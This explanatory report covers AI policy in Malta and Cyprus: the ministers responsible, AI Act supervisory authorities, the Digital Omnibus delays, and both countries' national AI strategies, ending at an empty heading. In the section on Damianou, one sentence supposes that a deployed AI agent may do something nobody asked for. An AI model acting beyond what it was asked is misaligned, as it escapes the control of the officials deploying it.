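# AI policy in Malta and Cyprus: ministers, national strategies and supervisory authorities

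## Who is in charge of AI policy in Malta and in Cyprus?

As of December 2026, the minister responsible for artificial intelligence in Malta is Silvio Schembri, who heads the Ministry for the Economy, Technology and Strategic Projects. In Cyprus it is Nicodemos Damianou, Deputy Minister of Research, Innovation and Digital Policy since January 2024. Both countries are EU member states with a national AI strategy and regulators that apply the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others according to risk.

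### Who sets policy and who enforces it

Each minister proposes laws, sets priorities and argues for money in the budget. Regulators, not ministers, carry out inspections and fine companies for breaking the AI Act. Other bodies often write the strategy or monitor its progress. Cyprus's cabinet, the Council of Ministers, assigned the drafting of the country's newest strategy to a National AI Taskforce of experts. Malta's government created an AI Governance Council in July 2026 to oversee the adoption of AI across the public administration, according to The Malta Independent's *Government establishes Artificial Intelligence Governance Council* (2026).

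The AI Act gives those regulators three roles. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market or in use, and can order corrections and impose fines. Most companies will deal with this body. A notifying authority approves and monitors the outside organisations that assess some high-risk AI systems (those that the Act subjects to strict duties, for example in hiring, education, credit or policing). According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how each country applies the Act, only certain biometric systems and AI in products that already needed a third-party check require this outside assessment. The single point of contact is the one authority in each state that deals with the Commission, other states and the public on the AI Act.

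One body may hold all three roles, as Cyprus's Commissioner of Communications, the telecoms and postal regulator, does. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) also holds all three, though it shares market surveillance with Malta's data protection commissioner. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, fall mostly outside national authorities' remit because the European Commission's AI Office supervises them.

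The regulator is separate from the minister because *Article 70* of the amended AI Act, published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". It also requires the state to give them enough money and enough staff who understand AI, and to report to the Commission on those resources every two years. A government can therefore strengthen or weaken its regulator through the budget, but it may not tell the regulator whom to investigate.

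### Malta: Silvio Schembri

In 2018 Schembri was parliamentary secretary for financial services, digital economy and innovation, a junior minister under the prime minister. In that post he announced a task force to write Malta's first AI strategy. Digital Watch's *Malta establishes task force to develop national AI strategy* quoted him as saying the aim was to put Malta "among the top 10 countries in the world with an AI policy".

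When Robert Abela became prime minister in January 2020, he promoted Schembri to economy minister but gave the digital brief to Clayton Bartolo, the new parliamentary secretary for financial services and digital economy. Bartolo held it until November 2020, when Abela made him tourism minister. The brief afterwards went back to Schembri, this time as part of a full ministry.

The current arrangement dates from June 2026. After that year's election Abela announced a cabinet of 21 ministers and two parliamentary secretaries, and moved many of them to new posts. Schembri was among the few who kept their roles, as The Malta Independent's *IN FULL* (2026) reported on 3 June. Two days later the government published a list of what each ministry covers. AI appears there by name under Schembri, in what The Malta Independent's *Government issues full list of ministerial responsibilities under Abela's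 new Cabinet* (2026) called one of the broadest remits in government. It comes first among his subjects, though only because they run in alphabetical order. The others are:

- the business registry, cooperatives, crafts and small businesses;
- communications and the digital economy;
- industry, industrial parks and hubs, and enterprise support schemes;
- investment promotion, government investments and privatisation;
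- the Freeport (Malta's container port) and strategic projects.

This is a ministry for business, and its recent AI measures are aimed at companies. Defending the 2027 Budget, Schembri announced €120 million in incentives for companies that invest in automation, AI and digitalisation, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern irid jagħmel ix-xogħol li jiddependi fuq il-ħaddiema barranin aktar għali* ("The government wants to make work that depends on foreign workers more expensive"). The same budget raises employers' costs for workers from outside the EU. Together, the two measures encourage firms that have relied on cheap labour from abroad to buy machines and software instead.

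The government also runs a programme for the general public, *AI għal Kulħadd* ("AI for Everyone"). More than 29,000 people, roughly one resident in twenty, registered and started it within seven weeks of its launch, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (July 2026). The figure does not show how many finished or what they learned.

Under the June list, the Office of the Prime Minister, rather than Schembri's ministry, remains responsible for Malta's public administration. A decision to bring an AI tool into government offices may therefore concern Abela's portfolio as much as Schembri's.

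### Cyprus: a deputy ministry and its three heads

Damianou's post is more senior than its title suggests. The Cypriot constitution of 1960 fixes the number of ministers and divides the posts between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Rather than amend it, governments since 2018 have created new departments by ordinary law and called them deputy ministries. A deputy minister runs a separate department and answers directly to the president. He attends the Council of Ministers but has no vote. In practice, the post is closer to Schembri's present job than to the one he held in 2018.

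Cyprus's Deputy Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digital Policy opened on 1 March 2020. It took over the government's IT department from the finance ministry and the electronic communications department from the transport ministry, and also became responsible for research and innovation policy. It therefore builds and runs much of the state's software as well as making technology policy.

Three people have led Cyprus's Deputy Ministry of Research, Innovation and Digital Policy. Kyriacos Kokkinos, a former IBM executive, led it from March 2020 until President Nicos Anastasiades's term ended in February 2023. Cyprus had approved its first AI strategy only weeks before he started, but the pandemic reached the island the month he took office, and much of his early work went into services people suddenly needed online, such as the Cyprus Flight Pass for incoming travellers. He also produced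 a general digital strategy for 2020 to 2025. Philippos Hadjizacharias succeeded him on 1 March 2023, under President Nikos Christodoulides, and stayed about ten months. He spent his first weeks dealing with cyberattacks on the land registry and the Open University of Cyprus. He also worked on Digital Citizen, a phone app for official documents, which was released to the public under his successor, Damianou.

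Damianou took over in the January 2024 reshuffle. On 9 November 2026 he told parliament that his department's budget for 2027 would be €150.2 million, with a further €62 million for digitisation projects in other ministries' budgets. He also said that the government had introduced more than 200 new digital services in two years, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Πάνω από 200 νέες ψηφιακές υπηρεσίες μέσα στα τελευταία δύο χρόνια* (2026). The budget figures cover digital government and research in general, so they don't show how much Cyprus spends on AI. In September he described AI as an opportunity rather than an inherent threat, and said the greater danger was people who misuse it or decide badly how to deploy it, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI should serve people, not replace them, says Cypriot deputy minister* (2026).

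Demetris Skourides, whose job is easily confused with Damianou's, is Chief Scientist for Research, Innovation and Technology. He advises the government on those subjects and, in that role, chairs the National AI Taskforce. He also chairs the Research and Innovation Foundation, which funds research. He can influence the government's aims, but Damianou controls the department and its budget. Kokkinos was also Chief Scientist before he became deputy minister. Skourides often speaks publicly about AI. On 1 December 2026 he urged Cypriot businesses to invest in it and to export their own technology instead of importing it, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus’ next big export could be the intelligence of its people* (2026).

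### Cyprus's EU presidency and the Digital Omnibus on AI

Cyprus held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU from January to June 2026, which gave it some influence over the AI Act. National governments pass EU laws in the Council, together with the European Parliament. The presidency chairs the governments' meetings and negotiates with Parliament on their behalf. It needs the other governments' support, so it can influence the pace of a law more easily than its content.

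The law was the Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed by the Commission on 19 November 2025, which amends the AI Act and delays parts of it. According to the European Parliament, Damianou told a parliamentary committee on 27 January 2026 that the presidency wanted quick progress on all the digital omnibus files. The presidency particularly emphasised the part on AI, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council wants to make progress on AI ‘omnibus’*.

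The Commission had proposed that the rules on high-risk systems start once it confirmed that the necessary technical standards were ready, with a delay of up to 16 months. The governments wanted fixed dates instead, according to *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. Companies would then know when to be ready, even if the standards were late again.

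Talks with Parliament broke down on 28 April after 12 hours, Foo Yun Chee reported for Reuters. Two days later Damianou opened an informal meeting of the EU's digital ministers in Nicosia. The agenda covered getting businesses to use AI, protecting children online and securing critical infrastructure, but the omnibus came up too. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said on arrival that his country favoured simplification but not deregulation, and saw no sense in going back on what governments had already agreed in the AI Act, according to CBN's *Promoting AI, protecting minors online and critical infrastructure are the focus*. Table.Media's *Informal telecoms council* (2026) reported on 1 May that Cyprus was working on a new negotiating mandate. Negotiators reached a deal within about a week.

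Damianou later counted the result among his achievements. "We secured the May agreement on the AI act and Omnibus VII", he said in a statement published with the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 9 June 2026* (2026). (Omnibus VII is the wider package to which the law belonged.) That is fair if "we" means the presidency as a whole, but Marilena Raouna, Deputy Minister for European Affairs, spoke for Cyprus when the Council settled its position, when negotiators struck the deal and when the Council adopted the law on 29 June. Damianou promoted the file and chaired the digital ministers while it was under negotiation, but there is little public sign that he led the bargaining.

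The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply. These are the dates it moved or added:

| Rule | Earlier date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems, such as hiring and credit tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
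| Duties for high-risk AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one working regulatory sandbox in each state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | 2 December 2026 |

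In a regulatory sandbox, companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision and guidance. The governments had asked for a deadline of December 2027 to set these up, but agreed to August 2027 in the talks with Parliament.

The Omnibus postponed only parts of the AI Act. The general starting date of 2 August 2026 stood, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes, and the original bans have applied since February 2025. But the delay for high-risk systems goes further than the table shows, because the strict duties apply to a system already on the market by the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting those duties. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

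The regulation's preamble attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to the many governments that were late in setting up their national authorities. The second reason hardly applies to Malta or Cyprus. By the Future of Life Institute's count, only nine of the 27 member states, including these two, had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 17 June 2026.

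## What did Malta plan in 2019, and what replaced that plan?

Malta launched its first national AI strategy on 3 October 2019. It was a plan to attract AI companies by offering them the whole country as a test site. The MDIA began rewriting the strategy in 2024 and has since published a replacement that puts people's well-being ahead of economic growth.

### The "ultimate AI launchpad"

The task force that Schembri announced in 2018 was called the Malta.AI Taskforce. He appointed its members that November from business, universities, law and data science. Wayne Grixti, the MDIA's chief technology officer, chaired it. The taskforce published an outline in March 2019, consulted the public on it, and had the full "Strategy and Vision for Artificial Intelligence in Malta 2030" ready by October.

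Malta aimed to become the "ultimate AI launchpad", where companies from any country could develop and test AI before selling it elsewhere. The taskforce treated Malta's small size as a selling point because a company could run a trial across the whole country, with its population of just under half a million, rather than in a single town or city of a larger state. Malta also had English as an official language and a centralised health information system, with many records going back 10 or 20 years.

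The plan had three pillars:

- **Investment, start-ups and innovation.** Measures included a visa for start-up founders, a state fund to invest alongside private investors, and a flat 15% income tax for three years for AI specialists earning over €52,000.
- **Public sector adoption.** The government would run six pilot projects. Officials asking for new technology would have to explain whether they had considered emerging technologies and, if not, why.
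- **Private sector adoption.** Companies would get advice, toolkits and financial help.

Three "enablers" supported the pillars: education and workforce, law and ethics (including a voluntary certification scheme for AI), and infrastructure, from computing power to software that can process Maltese.

The taskforce scheduled the groundwork for 2019 to 2022 and the wider vision for 2030. Funding came from many separate schemes and a central budget of about €2.5 million a year, according to the OECD's 2025 review, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. Gavril Flores, the MDIA's chief officer for strategy and policy, later counted €5 million for research and another €8 million for public-sector projects, in WhosWho.mt's *We want to be the most AI literate country in Europe*. Even allowing for Malta's size, these are small sums for a country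 that wanted to be in the world's top ten.

### Six pilots in public services

The six pilots were the most concrete promise in the strategy, and all were due by 2022. But Schembri didn't announce the money for them, a little over €4 million, until May of that year. MDIA's *Ministry for the Economy, European Funds and Lands Announces €4 Million Investment* breaks the sum down by project.

By then the health pilot had become much narrower. The taskforce had wanted to use the prescription records of more than 143,000 patients with chronic conditions to help doctors prescribe more safely, to plan preventive care and to save money on purchasing. The MDIA funded a tool that forecasts what the health service needs to buy.

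The traffic pilot was the most expensive. In 2022 the plan was to connect traffic lights, cameras and road message panels in one system. The Malta Independent (2026) reported that in May 2026 officials were still connecting systems so that AI could manage traffic flow. It is also unclear who paid for the pilot, because the MDIA promised €1.9 million but the OECD describes it as privately funded, with no state budget.

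| Pilot | Plan in 2019 | MDIA funding announced in 2022 | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | AI control of the lights at one key junction, better travel data, and a study of wider use | €1.9 million | Work on connecting systems still under way in May 2026 |
| Tourism | Personal suggestions for visitors, and forecasts of where they would go | €800,000 | Absent from the OECD's list of Malta's main AI initiatives |
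| Customer service | An assistant to draft replies to emails, and later a chatbot | €590,000 | Chatbot in service since 2023 |
| Water and electricity | Analysis of usage, and early warning of faults | Nearly €380,000 | The OECD gives aims but no results |
| Health | Safer prescribing, preventive care and cheaper purchasing | €300,000 | The OECD describes a forecasting tool but gives no results |
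| Education | Personalised learning for 1,000 pupils, and prediction of early school-leaving | €150,000 | Four-month trial with 500 pupils |

### What happened to the education pilot

The education pilot has the best public evidence of the six. In 2019 the education ministry planned to try an adaptive learning system with 50 educators and 1,000 pupils in primary and secondary schools. A second part of the pilot would predict which pupils were likely to leave school early, so that teachers could help them in time.

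Alexei Dingli, a professor at the University of Malta, led the trial in 2023 and 2024. *The transformative potential of Artificial Intelligence for Education* (Bezzina and Dingli, 2024) describes a mathematics app that 500 pupils and 38 teachers used for four months in eight primary schools. The app generates exercises from the syllabus, marks them and adjusts their difficulty to each child. It can also flag pupils who may need more support, which is different from predicting who will drop out.

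Scores rose by an average of 23% among the weakest quarter of pupils and by 8% among the middle half. The strongest quarter's scores didn't change significantly. Of the pupils who answered a questionnaire, 93% said they enjoyed the app. Teachers said it reduced their workload, but they had trouble with internet connections and wanted more detail on where pupils were going wrong.

These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the app works. Bezzina and Dingli describe no control group, so nobody can tell how much the same children would have improved in four months of ordinary lessons. Pupils who do badly on one test also tend to do better on the next, because bad luck often lowered their first score. This could explain some of the lowest scorers' gains. The app generated the tests, so some of the improvement may have come from pupils getting used to its style of question. Dingli also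 led the project he was assessing.

Official accounts make the project sound larger than this. The OECD reports that the app "supports approximately 55 000 students", with gains of up to 35%. Since the trial covered 500 pupils, the 55 000 appears to be the number the app could eventually reach. *AI education*, on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, describes widespread use of adaptive AI in Maltese classrooms as still in its early stages. The pilot produced a working app that children liked, but it came late, reached half the planned number of pupils and covered only one subject.

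### How much of the plan did the government carry out?

Almost all the evidence on this comes from the MDIA, which monitors the strategy and also runs many of its schemes. Grixti, who chaired the taskforce, now chairs the MDIA. Its progress tracker, MDIA's *Malta AI Strategy Action Points*, divides the 72 actions as follows:

| Part of the strategy | Actions | Established | In progress | "In communication" |
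|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, start-ups and innovation | 17 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Public sector adoption | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Private sector adoption | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Education and workforce | 22 | 13 | 3 | 6 |
| Legal and ethical framework | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Infrastructure | 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **72** | **39** | **18** | **15** |

The last column covers actions that were still being planned and actions that had become obsolete, according to the OECD, which took the same totals from the MDIA in 2024. The government had done best at setting up grants and incentives. It had finished few of the infrastructure projects and none of the four actions to help businesses adopt AI.

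The MDIA had therefore established 54% of the actions. Officials usually say 80%, which is roughly the total when actions in progress are included, but they define it in different ways. Slides from March 2025, published as *Review of AI at the National Levels* (2025) by TransFormWork 2, a project of European employers and unions, count 80% of measures as implemented, established or ongoing, and the other 20% as obsolete or never started. In the MDIA's *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026), its chief executive, Kenneth Brincat, wrote only of "over 80% implementation". Flores's 80% even includes measures that are "no longer applicable". The 54% is the safer figure for what was in place by 2024.

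Even that is hard to check, because two of the authority's pages conflict. The tracker lists seven of the twelve public-sector actions as established, but MDIA's *Malta AI Strategy & Vision 2030* gives the status of the whole public-sector pillar, including the pilots, as "being discussed". An established action may also be small. The AI research grant, which counts as established, funded four projects with about €25,000 each in 2022, its first year. By 2024 it had grown to 15 successful applications.

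The MDIA has also built some of what the taskforce asked for. In October 2025 it opened a national high-performance computer, which start-ups, researchers and public bodies can use to train AI models. Its innovation hub supported 57 start-ups by the end of that year, up from 7, according to the MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025. The report doesn't cover how those start-ups have fared.

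### Why the government dropped the "technology-first" approach

The taskforce finished its work three years before ChatGPT came out. It considered the idea of machines outthinking humans a distraction for policymakers and left it to academics, think tanks and "Hollywood producers". It also had high hopes for purpose-built language software. The University of Malta's *AI projects receive funding* (2021) reports that Schembri presented three projects on the Maltese language that year as "the fruit borne by the National Strategy for AI". One involved a talking toy to help children with literacy.

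Large language models soon made much of the 2019 plan outdated. In *Malta’s digital leap*, the journalist Kyle Patrick Camilleri reported that Brincat gave language technology as an example of what had dated quickly, and admitted that Malta was "a bit late" in making full use of AI's progress. In GovInsider's *Malta gave every citizen AI. Now what?*, Brincat also gave an economic reason for the change. The government saw AI in 2019 as a new niche industry that could drive growth, he said, but now that the economy is stronger, it sees AI as a tool for every part of society.

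Schembri made his case for the change in a newspaper article, *Malta’s realigned AI strategy*, while the new draft was out for consultation. He argued that general-purpose AI was now available to everyone, that the EU had passed the AI Act, and that the public expected more safety, accountability and fairness. He wrote that "AI must serve the community, not the other way around", and that economic benefits would follow as side effects.

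This is a real change from 2018, when he wanted a place in the world's top ten, but mostly one of emphasis. The first thing he wanted AI to do for the community was help small businesses compete, and in 2019 he had already promised benefits for all parts of Maltese society.

### The new strategy

The MDIA met more than 50 people from 30 organisations and studied about 50 national AI strategies before it wrote the draft, "Malta AI: Where Innovation Meets Trust for Well-Being". The consultation ran from 20 November 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to the Ministry for the Economy, Enterprise and Strategic Projects' *Realignment of the National AI Strategy* (2025). The cabinet launched the draft at a public meeting on 25 November. The final strategy is now out, according to MDIA's *Strategy and Vision for AI in Malta 2030*, which doesn't give a publication date.

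The draft contained 83 measures. MDIA's *National AI Strategy and Vision Realignment* arranges the strategy around two enablers (an informed public with a skilled workforce, and stronger regulation, security and support) and three pillars:

- data and infrastructure;
- the use of AI in public services and business;
- research and development.

The 2019 plan covered all of these subjects. The bigger changes are that the strategy now includes the arts, culture and sport, and that the MDIA plans to update it every year or two. The authority calls the strategy "evergreen" and doesn't want to wait years to remove measures that no longer make sense.

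Flores named one measurable target, which is for 27% of businesses to use AI by 2030. He put the share at 17.3% in 2025, up from 13.2% a year earlier. The TransFormWork 2 slides, citing the IMF, date the 13.2% to 2023, so his figures may be a year older than he suggested. Reaching 27% would take growth of about two percentage points a year, half the recent pace, so the target isn't very demanding. He also wants Malta to be the most AI-literate country in Europe, which is much harder to measure.

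### What businesses thought of it

Four days before the consultation closed, The Malta Chamber (2026), a business association, sent the MDIA its comments. It considered the strategy sound and forward-looking, but its main worry was whether the government would deliver it. Its members saw little detail on how much money each measure would get, when it would start or who would be responsible for it. They also found the support for small and medium-sized businesses too general, and thought delays in data and computing projects could hold up several other parts of the plan.

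The Chamber asked for a public dashboard, a review every six months, clearer guidance on complying with the AI Act and a national study of AI's effect on jobs. It also argued that the government should measure success by whether people use their new skills at work and whether their employers become more productive, not just by the number of courses and participants. This is a fair demand given how the MDIA reported on the first strategy.

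The government has dealt with some of this. According to its annual report, the MDIA assigned an owner to each measure during 2025, though evidently not in a way that satisfied the Chamber's members. The Chamber also wanted practical incentives for automation with AI, and Schembri's €120 million for companies in the 2027 budget is a step towards that. Neither step gives businesses a cost for each of the 83 measures.

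### Courses, civil servants and company incentives

The government launched its public course, *AI għal Kulħadd*, in May 2026 with Microsoft and OpenAI, so two of the biggest sellers of AI are helping to teach the public about it. The 29,000 early registrations show demand, but the Chamber had warned against relying on this kind of number. People who complete the training get a free subscription to an AI application. The Chamber had the better idea of using anonymised data from those subscriptions, which could show what people do with the application and where they get stuck.

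The 2019 plan left each ministry's chief information officer to find uses for AI in the civil service, but the government has since centralised this work. Its IT agency issued a policy on generative AI in September 2024, and in 2025 the government introduced Microsoft's Copilot assistant across the public service, according to Technology Record's *Malta launches national AI literacy programme in partnership with Microsoft and OpenAI*. The AI Governance Council, chaired by the government's Chief AI Officer, followed in July 2026, The Malta Independent reported.

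How much Malta now spends on AI is unclear. WhosWho.mt mentions a national investment of €100 million "earmarked for AI uptake", but Technology Record describes a budget commitment of the same size as funding for digitalisation. The €120 million of incentives for 2027 is not only for AI, so a company could presumably claim for a conventional packing machine or a new accounting system. The two totals may also overlap.

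## What do Cyprus's two national AI strategies commit it to?

Cyprus approved its first national AI strategy in January 2020 and its second on 10 November 2026. The first committed the government to broad aims and left a group of experts to work out targets, deadlines and costs later. The second aims for 75% of businesses to use AI by 2032, up from 9.3% in 2025, and for Cyprus to have at least 3,000 AI specialists by the same year. Neither strategy is a law, so the government faces no legal penalty if it misses a target. It has also not yet decided how to pay for major parts of the second strategy.

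### The strategy of 2020

The Department of Electronic Communications, then part of the transport ministry, drafted the first strategy with 16 experts from universities and research centres. It also collected views from officials, banks, accountancy firms and technology companies. The EU had encouraged every member state to produce a strategy by mid-2019, and the department took its four themes from the EU's own plan. They appear in the Department of Electronic Communications' *Εθνική Στρατηγική Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης (ΤΝ)* (2020) ("National AI Strategy"):

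- investment, including incentives for businesses to use AI, a centre of excellence and a start-up accelerator;
- data, including public datasets that different systems can share and a national portal for research data;
- skills, from new university programmes to attracting AI researchers;
- ethics, including a national committee on ethical and trustworthy AI.

The transport minister, Yiannis Karousos, said the strategy gave Cyprus the chance to become a pioneer in AI, though the country then ranked 19th in the EU, according to Cyprus Profile's *National AI strategy announced*.

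The strategy acknowledged that Cyprus had little money for technology and concluded that the country should target its spending. Yet its first goal was to promote AI in every kind of organisation, from universities and local councils to private companies, which is too broad to target spending. Its first action was to bring in another group of experts, who would set goals, timetables, performance indicators and budgets and report to the minister. The Council of Ministers therefore approved the strategy with much of the practical planning still to do.

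### Why the government rewrote it

Kokkinos's Deputy Ministry took over the strategy when it opened in March 2020. Officials prepared a revised version with an action plan that year, according to *National AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies.

There is little evidence of how much of that plan Cyprus carried out. Malta's MDIA publishes a list of its 72 actions and their status, but critics in Cyprus were still asking for a public tracker in 2026. The OECD mentions AI courses from the state training authority and some use of AI in healthcare and public services. The public sector's first generative AI application, a "Digital Assistant" on the government website, dates only from 2025, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Cyprus*.

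Damianou was already revising the strategy by June 2024, when he told a conference that the new version would focus more on applications, according to Cyprus Mail's *Damianou highlights strategic importance of AI and data at CITEA conference* (2024). The OECD also attributes the revision to this focus on applications, and to the rise of generative AI. Like Malta's taskforce, the Cypriot drafters had finished their work almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

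Businesses had also been slow to take up AI. After five years of a national strategy, 9.3% of businesses used AI, compared with an EU average of about 20%. The figure might have been lower without the strategy, or it might not, but the strategy clearly hadn't made Cyprus a pioneer.

### The Taskforce and its draft

The Council of Ministers set up the National AI Taskforce on 22 January 2025, with Skourides as chair and 11 members from government, business and universities, according to *Public Consultation* (2026) by OEB, the Cypriot employers' federation. The Taskforce, which had an advisory role, wrote the draft in coordination with the Deputy Ministry. The public consultation opened 18 months after the Taskforce was set up and ran from 21 July to 31 August 2026, during the summer holidays.

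The draft had eight objectives. The Taskforce wanted Cyprus to:

- become a place that companies and customers trust for AI;
- raise productivity;
- support AI companies;
- improve public services;
- train and attract specialists;
- secure its data and computing;
- strengthen oversight of AI;
- build national capability through partnerships.

CBN's *Cyprus launches public consultation on National AI strategy* gives the overall ambition, which is for Cyprus to be the leading AI hub in the Eastern Mediterranean by 2032. The approved strategy also includes this ambition.

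### How realistic are the targets?

To get from 9.3% of businesses using AI to 75% in seven years, Cyprus needs an increase of more than nine percentage points a year. Malta's target of 27% by 2030 requires about two points a year. The draft linked the 75% to the EU's Digital Decade goals, but the EU target is for 75% of companies to use at least one of AI, cloud computing or big data, which is much easier than reaching 75% with AI alone.

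It may still be possible if the government defines adoption broadly. An analysis of the draft, published by Cyprus Mail during the consultation, warned that cheap subscriptions and pilot projects could inflate the figure. It called for a definition of "adoption" that said whether experiments count and whether a system must be in regular use.

The draft also gave different targets for AI adoption, with 75% in one part and 50% for government and the priority sectors in another. Politis' *AI in Schools, Gesy and the Public Service* reported instead that the use of AI in education and employment would rise from 13% to 75%. The approved target makes clear that the 75% refers to businesses.

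The target of 3,000 specialists has a similar problem. The draft counted everyone from AI engineers and data scientists to "prompt engineers" and people with certificates. These groups need very different levels of training, so the government could reach 3,000 mostly through short courses. The Cyprus Computer Society, which represents more than 1,500 IT professionals, asked for separate figures for researchers, engineers, data professionals and specialists in particular sectors, as Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus AI strategy needs measurable results, CCS says* reported.

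Skourides proposed a better test than either number: in five years, people should judge the strategy by whether they have better healthcare, education, work and public services, not by how many AI systems the country has introduced (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus puts humans in charge of its AI future*, 2026). The main business target measures how widely companies use AI, which is closer to the approach he rejected.

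### The 15% and 12% figures

The government also has a scenario in which AI raises national productivity by up to 15% and GDP by up to 12% by 2032. Zakos (2026), in *Αυτή είναι η νέα Εθνική Στρατηγική για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* ("This is the new national strategy for AI"), reported that Damianou presented it as conditional on the necessary investments and reforms.

The Taskforce's draft contained the same figures but no economic model to show where they came from. Andreou and Tziouvas, two academics at the Cyprus University of Technology, supported the strategy's direction but argued that these figures were scenarios or targets, not established forecasts. They pointed to good evidence that AI can make individual workers and firms more productive. The size and timing of the effect on a whole economy are much less certain.

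They say several things have to happen in between. An employee who writes a report in half the time adds little if the company doesn't reorganise the work around it. The company may first have to buy new systems, clean up its data and retrain people, and the gains then have to spread to other firms. With earlier technologies, the results often took years of investment to show up in national statistics. Six years is a short time for all of that in an economy where fewer than one business in ten has started.

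The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If output per worker rose by 15% and total output by only 12%, Cyprus would need nearly 3% fewer workers than it otherwise would. Both figures are upper limits and may come from separate calculations, but the government should explain the figures, especially as it promises that AI will support workers rather than replace them.

### Applying AI instead of building large models

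Cyprus does not plan to compete with larger countries on the size of its data centres or by developing very large AI models. Damianou said the government would concentrate on using AI where it could create the most value for the country, in a written statement published in *Υπουργικό* (2026) ("Cabinet"). He named the public sector as the main priority, along with five parts of the economy where Cyprus already has expertise:

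- financial services and fintech;
- health;
- tourism and hospitality;
- legal services;
- shipping and maritime transport.

This is probably the soundest decision in the strategy. According to the critique in Cyprus Mail, France can attach more than €100 billion of announced private investment to its AI plans, and Cyprus cannot come close to that. A Cypriot company has a better chance of selling software that helps shipowners or banks follow complicated rules, because the country already has customers and specialists in those fields. The draft's priority sectors were criticised in the same article, however, for leaving out the growing IT industry, which would have to build much of this software.

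Cyprus will depend on models and cloud services from abroad, which is the weakness of the approach. The Taskforce's answer was "AI sovereignty", under which Cyprus would keep control of its most important infrastructure, data and skills, and work with foreign partners on anything that needs greater scale. Andreou and Tziouvas considered this well suited to a small economy, which needs enough knowledge and control to keep its freedom of action but doesn't need to make its own chips or models.

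The government also wants to promote Cyprus as a trustworthy European base for AI companies. But the AI Act applies in all 27 member states, so compliance alone gives Cyprus no advantage. To gain one, it would need regulators that companies find quicker, clearer or more helpful than those elsewhere.

### Computing power and government systems

Cyprus has good internet connections, with fibre coverage of 95.5% and 5G across the country, but too few data centres and computers suited to AI. Under the draft, the state would build some secure capacity for sensitive work and give Cypriot organisations access to the rest through European programmes. The plans included access to EuroHPC, the EU's network of supercomputers, and a project called Pharos-CY. It shares its name with Pharos, an EU-backed "AI factory" in Greece that gives companies and researchers computing time and advice.

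Funding for the state's own AI infrastructure is much less certain. The Taskforce proposed only that officials produce a roadmap and funding plan by 2028, which leaves four years to pay for and build the infrastructure.

A government cloud, on which ministries can run shared software, had a tighter schedule. Work was due to start in September 2026, the first part of the design was due by December, and three government applications were due to be running on the cloud by March 2027. The state was still procuring the platform when the draft came out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus sets out ambitious roadmap for artificial intelligence*.

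The Taskforce wanted ministries to share AI tools on this cloud instead of each buying its own. A system that reads documents, for example, could serve both the tax office and the land registry. Other shared tools would answer questions in several languages, check people's identities and help officials find government policies. Each ministry would appoint an AI Officer and write its own plan for using AI. The Taskforce set a target of cutting citizens' waiting times by 40%.

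Poor data could delay these plans. Public bodies store information in different formats, and many collected it only for their own daily work. The Taskforce proposed common standards and secure connections between databases, so that systems could exchange information without storing it all in one place. This work is less visible than a chatbot but more important, because an assistant needs access to a citizen's application to explain why it is late.

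The flagship projects in the draft included an assistant to search government knowledge, tools to detect procurement fraud, forecasts of tourist demand and AI support for shipping. In health, a national data repository would support tools that help prioritise patients and coordinate their care. Doctors would still make the final clinical decisions. Half of health professionals would receive AI training by 2032.

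### Schools and jobs

The approved strategy includes an AI literacy programme, run by the education ministry, for children aged 6 to 18 in four age groups. Damianou said the aim was to measure pupils' skills and whether AI improved their learning, as well as how often they used it, which is a higher standard than the government has set for businesses.

Adults will be offered training for civil servants and retraining for particular occupations, starting with a small pilot for 1,000 people in a workforce of around half a million. Damianou said AI should raise productivity and not "silently" replace employees. The critique in Cyprus Mail called this a reasonable preference but no guarantee, since AI could reduce demand for administrative, legal, financial and customer-service work. Law and finance are also two of the five sectors where the government most wants companies to use AI.

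### Damianou on the dangers of AI

In September, Cyprus Mail reported Damianou's view that people who misuse AI or deploy it badly are a greater danger than the technology itself. Several of the draft's safeguards fit this view. Under the draft, citizens should know when a public body is using AI and be able to speak to a person and challenge important decisions. Skourides added that nobody should have to use a digital service without access to a human operator. The draft also included checks for bias, human review of sensitive decisions and rules for withdrawing systems that don't work.

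But human misuse and poor planning don't account for every risk. The Cyprus Computer Society asked for separate national rules on generative AI, covering the reliability of models and "agents", which are AI systems that can take actions themselves. An official may choose an agent for a sensible purpose, and it may still do something nobody asked for. Even if that counts as a bad deployment decision, the official needs technical tests to foresee it.

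### What changed between the draft and the final strategy

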